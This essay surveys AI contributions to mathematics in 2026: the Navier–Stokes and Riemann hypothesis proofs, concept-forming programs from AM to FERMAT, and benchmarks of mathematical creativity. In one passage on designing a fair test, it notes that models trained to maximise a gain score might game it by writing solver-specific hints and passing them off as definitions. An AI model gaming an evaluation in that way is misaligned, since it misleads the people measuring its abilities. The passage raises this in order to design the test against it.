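Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the strategy that worked. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most of their colleagues were using computers to simulate a likely breakdown and then proving that the numerical errors were harmless. Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had done this in 2013 for fluid in a cylinder, using the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that needed no computer.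 He and Córdoba build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into what he calls an "infinite cascade". The combined flow has a singularity. The force for each layer was smooth, but the combined force could be rough, so their results did not meet the prize problem's conditions.

A simple calculation shows why this is difficult. From any solution of the equations, one can make a copy half the size that moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. Infinitely many such copies, run one after another, would finish in 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 of the time the first one takes, and their speeds would grow without limit. But each copy would need a force eight times as strong as the last, so the total force would be far from smooth. The calculation also ignores the effect the copies would have on each other. A successful cascade needs forces that weaken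 very quickly as the layers shrink, while the speeds keep growing.

OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work on the Euler equations for about 50 hours, and they found a singularity. It then had about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, work on Navier–Stokes. They sent one another almost five million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. The solution is a vortex. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

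Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge announced closely related results 12 hours before OpenAI. With help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's, they had obtained a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. Their Navier–Stokes proof was unverified and covered only a somewhat easier version of the problem. OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to prove the Euler result and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Both teams relied heavily on the cascade and appear to have found a way to keep the force smooth.

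People therefore supplied the main concept. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already used the cascade on several systems of equations, which makes it a reusable concept. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The models found the missing step, which was enough to settle a famous question but counts as an auxiliary construction until somebody uses it on another question. To grade it higher, a reader would have to find in the proof a general device for smoothing the force, rather than a long calculation that works only for this vortex.

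If the two teams found that step independently, any strong model that started from the cascade could probably have found it too. But Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to his work with Alpöge, and those involved give conflicting accounts. OpenAI says that rumours that the pair had solved a prize problem inspired its attempt. Even an inaccurate rumour of this kind helps a searcher, because it suggests which problem is ready to be solved.

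### Counting the zeros on a line

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts are between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that these other zeros all have real part 1/2, which would place them on one vertical line.

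These zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. One way to measure the spread is to add log p for every power of a prime p up to x. Up to 10, the sum includes log 2 three times (for 2, 4 and 8), log 3 twice, and log 5 and log 7 once each, for a total of about 7.8. For large x the total is close to x, and each zero contributes a wave to the difference. The wave's height grows like x raised to the zero's real part. When x is a trillion, a zero on the line gives a wave with a height of about a million divided by the zero's distance from 0. For a zero with real part 3/4, the million becomes a billion. If the hypothesis is true, the primes are therefore spread as evenly as the zeros allow.

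By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. In August an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner, whose part consisted mostly of messages such as "keep going", told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, refereed one another's arguments and searched 54 papers to check that the result was new.

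Claude's idea was to count zeros using a quadratic form, an expression such as

2x² + 2xy + 2y²

One can choose new axes that remove the mixed term and turn any such form into a sum of squares with coefficients, here 3 and 1. The number of positive coefficients is the same whichever such axes one chooses. André Weil had associated a quadratic form with the zeta function, in which zeros on the line give positive directions and zeros off the line give negative ones, so the signs give information about where the zeros are.

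There is a way to count positive coefficients without calculating any of them. Write the form as a table of numbers, with 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. The diagonal entries add up to the same total as the coefficients, since 2 + 2 = 3 + 1. The squares of all four entries add up to the same total as the squares of the coefficients, since 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 9 + 1. Call the first total T and the second S. If T is positive, the number P of positive coefficients satisfies

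P ≥ T²/S

The positive coefficients add up to at least T, because negative ones can only lower the total. If P numbers add up to at least T, their squares add up to at least T²/P. So S is at least T²/P, which means P is at least T²/S. For example, if T is 80 and S is 100, at least 64 coefficients are positive.

Claude's argument likewise gets information about the size of a form from two totals of this kind, which number theorists can estimate using the primes. Anthropic says the key step was treating the whole space together, with its positive and negative parts and its mixed terms. The other ingredients were already in the literature. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they relied on the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, made them work without that assumption. Claude combined this research with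 a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, thought the result went beyond routine combination. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* quotes him as saying that the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". He also saw no way to get from the result to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even a figure of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the total, as perfect squares do among the whole numbers.

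Here the model supplied the idea, and the only known human contribution to the search was encouragement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw this as evidence that AI can do research rather than only solve problems people give it. Claude did turn from the problem it was given to a related one, but mathematicians had already been working on the related problem for decades. The counting argument is so far an auxiliary construction. It could well become a reusable concept, because nothing in the inequality is specific to the zeta function and number theorists want to locate the zeros of many other functions.

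### A substitute for multiplicity

The proof of the full hypothesis in November took a different route, starting from a related problem that Weil had solved around 1940. Weil considered equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 when only remainders on division by a prime matter, and proved a limit on how far the number of solutions can differ from the expected number. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for equations of this type.

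Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. For instance, (x − 5)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 5. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, N is at most d/m. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can therefore have at most 100 zeros of multiplicity 10. The bound improves as the multiplicity rises, provided that the degree doesn't rise as fast.

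One can usually establish multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly and checking that each derivative is also zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Stepanov's method does not carry over directly to ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude instead use theta lifts, an established operation that turns a highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. In the new proof, a long chain of these lifts serves the same purpose as high multiplicity.

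Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives enough detail to see why the length of this chain matters. Take the primes up to x that do not split in a chosen number system, as 3 does not split among the numbers a + bi. Liu gives them suitable weights, adds them up, and subtracts the expected total. Call what is left R. To prove the hypothesis, it is enough to show that, for any small δ > 0, R is eventually no larger than a constant times

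x^(−1/2 + δ)

Liu proves this by trapping a determinant, a single number calculated from a large table, between two bounds. The table comes from functions at the end of the chain. An analytic calculation shows that the determinant would be small if R were large. Arithmetic shows that it can't be too small, for much the same reason that a whole number other than 0 can't be closer to 0 than 1 is. If the chain has m lifts, then after taking logarithms, rescaling and merging the various error terms into one quantity E, the comparison looks like this:

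A − E ≤ A − mR + E

The large quantity A cancels, which leaves R ≤ 2E/m. Liu can keep E below any small power of x. The chain has about √x lifts, so dividing by m gives the required bound. With the same errors but about x^(1/4) lifts, the argument would only rule out zeros with real part above 3/4.

The remaining steps use more familiar analysis. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push R above its bound, so there are none. There are none to the left either, because by symmetry a zero with real part 0.3 would come with another with real part 0.7. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, therefore identifies the arithmetic bound as the difficult part.

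### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Some of the groundwork came from another company's AI. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, including one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026). Under this weaker hypothesis, the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region known to contain them, but need not lie on the central line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Alpöge recognised that a different argument in the release was Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

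Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. Its timeline runs from OpenAI's determinant argument on 6 October to a proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. The announcement suggests the following division of work:

| Contribution | Source |
|---|---|
| A determinant argument like Stepanov's, without multiplicity | OpenAI's October release |
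| The plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and the choice of a matching setting for the real problem | Alpöge |
| The decision to try chains of theta lifts | Alpöge and Claude together |
| A chain of about √x lifts | Claude |
| Much of the technical work on theta lifts | Claude |

Alpöge writes that after he had guided Claude to the right setting, it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He cites the length of the chain as one of tens of such moments. He expects the length to astonish other mathematicians, but adds that it could hardly have been anything else. The inequality above supports both reactions. Once somebody knows that the error is divided by the number of lifts, √x is the obvious number to aim for, because it gives exactly the Riemann hypothesis. It takes much more imagination to expect that anyone could control a chain whose length grows with x.

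This is one participant's recollection, written within days of the discovery, and Claude compiled the timeline. Alpöge also says that he has little mastery of the relevant theory of highly symmetric functions and may have described some of Claude's steps badly. Claude therefore probably did more than fill in details he had already planned, and it may have introduced important ideas that he did not recognise as such.

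In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof in an enormous library and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that this wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. The comparison also leaves out how Alpöge knew where to search. By his account, he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and his analogy with Stepanov's proof determined where Claude looked.

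The central idea therefore seems to have come from both Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge wanted a replacement for multiplicity and knew roughly what it should do. Claude made a decisive proposal about its form and did much of the work to show that it existed.

### What mathematicians can tell from the proof so far

The original proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide to it with the help of several models. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a draft of 22 November that runs to 265 pages but still depends on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that two days later *The Register* quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

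The proof then quickly became shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and a more readable one of 300,000 lines. Liu's written proof follows Sernau's arrangement in about 700 pages, replacing all references to the Lean code with proofs or results from the literature. Liu used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help draft and check it. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from a bound on a sum over primes, which is the easier half of the argument. It did not derive the key arithmetic estimate behind that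 bound, and this harder half still has no short explanation.

Zador, who is not a mathematician, says that as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and Liu's reliance on existing results fits this view. On present evidence, the proof is closer to Tao's second possibility, a new connection between known areas. It could still contain a new concept, because a concept can be built entirely from older ideas, as the degree of a vertex is. Liu's paper introduces dozens of quantities in about eight pages of notation, but most are auxiliary constructions that set the sizes and error terms for this one argument.

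The chain of lifts is the best candidate for something more. On 29 November Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released proofs of the Riemann hypothesis for further zeta functions, those of two broad families of number systems. Both used the same combination of theta lifts and a determinant. The method is therefore already reusable in a narrow sense, rather like OpenAI's criterion for non-sofic groups. But these cases are among the most closely related to the original problem, and Alpöge had expected the method to extend to them.

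Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains a concept of wider use, or the beginnings of a conceptual framework. Mathematicians would first have to define the replacement for multiplicity without the fields, weights and error terms that Liu chooses for this argument. They would then need to show that it explains why the bound holds, perhaps by keeping it and changing everything else in the proof, as Francesco Fournier-Facio did with the non-sofic group. They would also have to check that the same definition isn't already in the literature under another name. The strongest evidence would be its use in solving a problem that isn't a version of the Riemann hypothesis. Historians would need the full record of Alpöge's conversations with Claude to establish who first had the concept.

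## Programs asked to invent definitions and questions

People posed nearly all the problems that language models solved in 2026, so any new concept was a by-product of the solution. For fifty years, researchers have been building other programs whose whole task is to invent concepts, conjectures or questions. Such a program needs a supply of possible definitions and a way to choose the few worth keeping, and choosing has proved much harder.

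### AM and its 115 starting concepts

In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Douglas Lenat (1976) described a program that began with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union and equality. He gave it no numbers and no notion of proof. AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 fields, including its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most fields were blank, and all AM did was fill them in. Sometimes this produced a new concept, with blank fields of its own.

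About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, guided AM. They placed tasks on an agenda, each with reasons for doing it, and AM repeatedly took the task with the best reasons. One heuristic was to try a weaker version of a condition if ten times as many things failed it as met it. AM found very few pairs of equal sets, so it weakened equality and arrived at the condition of having the same number of members.

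Other heuristics led from there to the primes. One was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation, which for multiplication means breaking a number into its divisors. Another was to collect the inputs for which an operation gives extreme results. The numbers above 1 with the fewest divisors are the primes. AM also proposed the opposite extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12 and 60, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied in 1915.

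Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that the program AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems in one hour. They included the conjecture that every number factors into primes in only one way. By restricting addition to primes, AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Lenat acknowledged that AM had found no mathematics on its own that was new to mankind, and that one could judge only in hindsight whether a concept was worthwhile. Many of its concepts weren't, such as Insert-o-Equal, which tested whether two things were equal and then put the answer, true or false, into a set. In his later chapter *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat asked whether to judge such a program by its results, by the route it took, or by the distance between its start and its finish. AM did remarkably well by distance, since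 it got from sets to number theory, though this assumes that the distance was as great as it looked.

### Why AM stalled

After its early successes AM produced little of interest. In 1983 Lenat, in *EURISKO*, offered an explanation that also accounts for the successes. AM represented its concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, and it made new concepts by altering the code. A test for whether two lists are equal shows how well this could work. In Python, it might be:

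```
def same(a, b):
    if a == [] or b == []:
        return a == b
    return a[0] == b[0] and same(a[1:], b[1:])
```

The function compares the first items of two lists and then calls itself on the rest of each list. Without `a[0] == b[0] and`, it no longer compares items and returns True exactly when the lists have the same length, so a test for equal lists becomes a test for equal numbers of items.

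Lenat concluded that such edits often gave useful mathematics because LISP and mathematics are closely related. John McCarthy had designed LISP with ties to the foundations of mathematics. The choice of language therefore helped AM form concepts, because people had already arranged the space it searched so that good definitions were a few edits apart.

Heuristics had no such relation to LISP, so when Lenat applied the same kinds of edits to them, hoping to get better rules, the results were almost always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown likewise attribute AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it entered. Its rules about sets had taken it as far as number theory, but it needed new rules for number theory itself.

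*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) gives a different reason, based on partly rebuilding the program. To get to numbers, AM used a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced every item in a list with the same token, T, so any list of three things became (T T T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Haase argues that AM had only produced a particular kind of list, and that Lenat supplied the connection between (T T T) and all collections of three things. CANONIZE also recognised only a few simple changes to lists, so it could do nothing with its own output, and AM used it just once. Haase concludes that a discovery program can keep going only if the concepts it forms can be used to form more.

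In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase's work partly answers this criticism. Researchers would need experiments that changed one thing at a time to show how much of AM's stall came from missing heuristics and how much from concepts it couldn't build on.

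### From HR to FERMAT

HR, a program that Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, had a simpler design. It built definitions with a small set of production rules and ranked them with short formulas called interestingness measures. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) generalised HR into FERMAT, a system in which a program can learn which concepts to develop.

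FERMAT treats the growth of a theory as a sequence of moves. At any moment, its state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems produced so far, with links that record which ones were used to make which. A move adds a definition, adds a conjecture, or tries to prove or refute a conjecture. Nine rules produce definitions. Starting from zero, equality and the operation "add one", they can reach the primes like this:

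```
x + n          apply "add one" to x, n times
x × n          start from 0 and add x, n times
x divides y    there is some z with x × z = y
d(y)           the number of x that divide y
y is prime     d(y) = 2
```

Four more rules produce conjectures that one definition implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a definition, or that only the things on a given list satisfy it. In number theory, FERMAT passes each conjecture to the automatic prover Z3, which has two seconds to prove it or find a counterexample.

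The rules produce dull definitions as easily as interesting ones. Replacing the 2 in the last line with 1 gives the numbers with exactly one divisor, and 1 is the only such number. Applying every rule to everything would soon produce far too many definitions to explore, so a program needs an interestingness measure to choose among them.

HR's measures for judging definitions are easy to compute, but they can give poor definitions high scores. Applicability is the share of known examples that satisfy a definition. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, ten are even and eleven are "semi-even", meaning even or equal to 17, so the worse definition scores higher. Parsimony is higher for definitions with few inputs and outputs, and is the same for these two. Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of construction steps. Evenness correctly scores higher than semi-evenness on this measure, but many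 trivial definitions would also score higher than primality. Productivity measures how much of the theory uses a definition. This is closer to what mathematicians value, but a program can raise any definition's productivity by deriving many pointless definitions from it.

### A language model writes the measure

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write the interestingness measures instead. Each measure is a short Python program that takes a definition and the current theory and returns a score. To test a measure, they used it to guide FERMAT in 60-second runs and counted how many targets on a list FERMAT reached. For number theory, the list had 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems, mostly from an introductory textbook. They ranged from the fact that every number divides itself to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list had 67 targets about a finite field with 27 elements, a number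 system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

Their method, EvoAbstract, evolves programs over many rounds. GPT-4o-mini receives some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them, FERMAT tests the new programs, and those that score well become the basis for further variations. The search runs for 64 rounds in four separate populations. Every eight rounds, the model also looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and saves them in a library as named functions that later programs can call. For comparison, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the same search without the library, which is essentially an earlier method called FunSearch.

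The table gives the average number of targets reached in a run. For the two evolved measures, it averages the results of the best program from each of four searches.

| Interestingness measure | Starting from zero and "add one" | Starting from basic arithmetic | In the 27-element field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of moves | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility, the best of HR's measures | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
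| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one attempt, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best of those 64 programs | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolved without a library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved with a library | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Asking GPT-4o directly for a measure worked little better than making random moves. Its programs tended to favour definitions with long histories and many connections, which drew the search away from the targets. Repeated testing and revision improved the results greatly, but the best average was still only 24 out of 180, about 13% of the list.

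The results give no good reason to think the library helped. Its lead of 1.6 targets in basic arithmetic is much smaller than the standard deviation of 10.5 across the four searches, and it came second in the other two settings. In those two, it sped up the early rounds, but later the model kept returning to the functions it had already saved.

The evolved programs reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors when they started from "add one". They also reached powers and primes when they started from basic arithmetic. They had much more trouble with conjectures. In the finite field, for example, they found the operation of adding an element to itself three times but missed the conjecture that the result is always zero. By the time a run reached the primes, the theory was so large that useful moves involving them were hard to find. The best measures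 also overrated equality, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

These results are weak evidence that language models can form mathematical concepts. People wrote the production rules that generated every definition counted in the table. The model supplied only guidance on what to explore, which is an implicit concept at most. Even that guidance may not carry over to other subjects, because the search selected programs for reaching the same targets later used to score them. A measure evolved on number theory and then used in the finite field would be better evidence of general mathematical taste.

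One function in the library compares the number of examples with the number of non-examples, much like HR's applicability measure. Another scores the variety of rules in a definition's history, which HR's measures did not do. The model named these functions and used them in later programs, so they are small reusable concepts, though they belong to software rather than number theory.

A current model would probably score higher than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, but it would still have to work with the thirteen rules FERMAT provides. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that how a program could invent such rules itself is still an open problem. AM stalled on a similar problem, because it could apply its heuristics but not find good new ones.

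### Asking a model for research problems

A current model can also write in the ordinary language of mathematics, without production rules. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, tried this in March with questions rather than definitions. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 in two roles. One model proposed a problem in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and explained why it was good. The other checked that the problem made sense, was unsolved and didn't just restate a known theorem. It also judged the problem on insight, links between fields and simplicity of statement. The first model then revised the problem until the second accepted it.

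Chen and Jiang asked for five problems on each of 200 topics, which should give 1,000, but the result was 665, and they do not explain the difference. They report that human verification found many of the 665 to be unknown to experts and of research value. They do not say how many, who the experts were, or whether they searched the literature systematically.

They print two of the problems in full, and the first shows why these details matter. It concerns exotic spheres, which have the shape of an ordinary sphere but a different notion of smoothness. It also uses a theorem that every infinite space that never curves like a saddle is built around a finite core, called its soul. The soul of an endless cylinder, for example, is a circle. The task includes determining whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of such a space, and how few extra dimensions the space needs.

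Put that way, the question has a quick answer. Karsten Grove and Wolfgang Ziller proved in 2000 that some seven-dimensional exotic spheres can be given a shape that never curves like a saddle. Extending such a sphere along a straight line, as a circle is extended into a cylinder, adds only one dimension and gives a space with the exotic sphere as its soul. The problem also covers spaces that twist around the sphere, which this argument does not settle. But the model presents the two questions as equivalent, and neither the checking model nor the human verification corrected this.

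Chen and Jiang admit that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture. Both printed examples combine established notions, such as exotic spheres, souls and spaces of possible shapes, without defining a new one. Finding an unasked question among existing definitions is useful, and a good question can lead somebody to a concept, but finding one is by itself closer to recombination. Because it is difficult to tell whether a question is new, experts would probably need to examine a random sample of the 665 alongside problems written by mathematicians, without knowing which were which.

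### Benchmarks for mathematical creativity

Two earlier benchmarks tried to score models on creativity. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CreativeMath, which uses 400 competition problems. The model is given one or more known solutions to a problem and has to find a different one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with correct and new solutions in 67% of cases. GPT-4o solved nearly as many problems correctly, but only 30% of its answers were both correct and new.

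The judges were three language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues also report that about 95% of the new solutions differed from every human solution they had collected, which they take as a sign that the models can go beyond existing human knowledge. However, 246 of the 400 problems had only one human solution in the test, so any solution to those problems that differed from the one the model was shown automatically differed from all of them. A different solution also need not involve a new concept. For example, someone can solve a geometry problem with coordinates instead of similar triangles, but both methods are already known.

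*DeepMath-Creative* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ranks the creation of new concepts as the highest form of mathematical creativity, above new methods and new examples, but tests only the ability to construct examples, because examples are easier to check. Most of its 179 problems are at undergraduate level. Among the models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at about 70%, and none of the models produced a useful strategy for open problems.

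One question was whether gHg⁻¹ must be the whole of an infinite group H if it lies inside H. The answer is no, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered a proof that it must. For example, let H consist of the shifts that move every point on a line by a whole number, and let g double every point's distance from zero. Undoing the doubling, shifting by n and doubling again moves every point by 2n, so gHg⁻¹ contains only the shifts by even numbers, which are not all of H.

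Newer models can solve problems far harder than those in the test. They have contributed, for example, to the counterexamples to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. The OpenAI model's criterion for non-sofic groups used conditions of the kind that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had misinterpreted, in which gΓg⁻¹ lies inside Γ. These results show that models can construct examples, which *DeepMath-Creative* had called into question. They are much weaker evidence about whether models can create the concepts that the paper ranks highest.

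### Familiar arithmetic under unfamiliar names

A model that invents a definition must be able to reason with it, even though nothing in its training text uses it. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026), Lixing Li tested this ability with the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that builds up arithmetic from a few axioms. Li took 68 theorems from the game and replaced the names of operations, axioms and earlier results with partly or wholly random characters, so a model could no longer recognise addition by its name. The model had to prove each theorem using only the renamed definitions, the theorems before it and a few basic proof commands.

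Li tested five models at six levels of scrambling, with five attempts at each theorem. All five models took longer when the names were scrambled, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved significantly fewer theorems. Li reports that GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models kept the same accuracy, but the results show only that any change was not statistically significant. If scrambling had no effect on GPT-5, differences at least as large as those Li saw would still arise by chance about 9% of the time, so a small loss is quite possible.

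The result suggests that some models in use by early 2026 could work with definitions whose names gave no clue to their meaning. But the structure was still ordinary arithmetic, as Li acknowledges, and a model may recognise it without showing this in its output. Li proposes using new and unusual axioms instead. A model could prove all 68 theorems in the current test without choosing any definitions, and the proposed version would also test reasoning within a theory that somebody else had designed.

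### What a fair test would need

None of these studies solves all three of the following problems. Mathematicians recognise a good definition largely by its later use, which takes time. A language model that produces a known definition may remember it rather than invent it. And any simple score, such as applicability or productivity, is high for some worthless definitions.

Testing models on definitions that were not in their training data would prevent them from recalling the answers. First Proof uses unreleased papers to test proofs, and the same approach could be extended to definitions. The organisers would give the model the questions that motivated an unreleased paper and the published work it builds on, withhold the paper's new definitions and lemmas, and ask the model to propose its own definitions. For a larger test, developers could train a model only on text from before a certain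 date and see whether it proposes concepts that mathematicians adopted afterwards.

Agreement with the later literature can't be the only standard, because a model might propose a good definition that nobody else has thought of. A better test would measure what the definition lets a solver do. Let sᵢ be the chance that a solver finishes problem i within a fixed amount of computing time, and let tᵢ be its chance when it also has the new definition f. Over m problems, the average gain is

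G(f) = [(t₁ − s₁) + (t₂ − s₂) + … + (tₘ − sₘ)] / m

This is a direct measure of reuse. Unlike a measure of description length, it takes into account how hard a solution is to find.

Suppose a solver finishes 30% of the problems alone, 45% with the model's definition, and 60% with the one that mathematicians eventually adopted. The model's definition would add 15 percentage points, half the gain from the human one. The organisers should also try a placebo, an equally long but useless definition such as "even or equal to 17". If the placebo brought a similar gain, the extra text would be helping for some reason unrelated to its content.

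The organisers would have to choose the problems independently and keep them from the model until it had fixed its definition. Otherwise the model could build solutions into the definition, or tailor it to one problem. Some problems should come from neighbouring fields, to test whether the definition is a reusable concept or an auxiliary construction. The organisers should also record how much computing time the model spent finding the definition, and how much of the search space people had prepared for it.

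A very strong solver might do equally well without the definition, or work it out for itself, in which case the gain would be zero even if the definition would help people a lot. The test would therefore also need weaker solvers and, ideally, some mathematicians. Models trained to maximise G might learn to write hints that suit one particular solver, such as "try induction", and present them as definitions. Changing the solver between training and testing would make such hints less rewarding.

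Even a careful test of this kind would favour concepts that soon prove useful. When the Legendre symbol was introduced, no test could have measured its value as a precursor of the Artin symbol. Conceptual frameworks would do worse, because a fixed list of questions leaves out the new ones they raise. On a list of equations to solve, Peano's definition of a vector space might have had little advantage over the older grids of coefficients.

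## The argument that language models search where mathematicians form concepts

Language models have solved famous problems, but no experiment has yet shown that they can invent good definitions on request. Some mathematicians explain the difference by arguing that models succeed through search, where people would form concepts. The argument has four premises:

1. Wide knowledge and many fast attempts explain the successes so far.
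2. Published proofs hide how people found them, so models see few examples of discovery in training.
3. Training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for a fruitful definition.
4. Problems with deep, wide search trees require a judgement about promising directions that models lack.

*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this argument. Gowers published the essay on 12 August, a few days after OpenAI released its ten solutions, which he calls extraordinarily impressive. He thinks models will probably overcome the weaknesses he describes, and quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that some coverage still presented him as a plain sceptic.

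One of his arguments was that models couldn't be better than people at every part of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results, and none had appeared. Eight weeks later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The release doesn't show that models are better at everything, but sceptics can no longer cite a lack of results as evidence that they aren't.

### Why "good at counterexamples" is too simple

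Nearly all the most famous results from models up to August were examples or counterexamples, such as the Jacobian map and the non-sofic group. Gowers rejects the explanation that models are simply good at finding objects that exist, partly because it is hard to say which results count as finding an object.

Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that there is a positive constant c such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional spaces of a certain kind that are at least cn apart, by a standard measure of how much their notions of length differ. Both statements begin with "there is" and continue with "every", but Vinogradov's result is clearly a theorem and Gluskin's an example. The hard part for Vinogradov was writing an arbitrary large odd number as a sum of three primes, while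 for Gluskin it was finding the two spaces.

Proving ordinary theorems also requires finding things. Suppose someone wants to show that the first n odd numbers always add up to a perfect square. Knowing only that the sum is a perfect square for one value of n doesn't help with the next. Knowing that the sum is n² does help, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². The person proving the theorem has to find this stronger statement, so a solver with a general talent for finding things would be good at proving theorems too.

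Gowers suggests that models are good at certain ways of searching, and that these happen to produce many examples. He lists eight methods of finding an example. Four seem well suited to a fast solver with wide knowledge: trying standard examples, building an object step by step to meet a list of easy conditions, choosing one at random, and showing that almost any choice works. Three others depend more on sensing whether an approach is making progress: trying to prove that no such example exists, correcting a failed guess, and leaving the object unspecified while working out what it must satisfy.

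A small puzzle shows how much work the last of these can save. What is the smallest number above 1 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6? Trying 2, 3, 4 and so on reaches the answer, 61, on the sixtieth attempt. Someone who calls the number x and asks what conditions it must meet will notice that x − 1 is divisible by all five numbers, and therefore by 60.

### Wide knowledge and many attempts

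Experts' reactions support the first premise. Gowers says that people are often amazed that a model has solved a problem, then realise that a suitable specialist could have found the approach with a small hint. Several of the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof and the non-sofic group said much the same.

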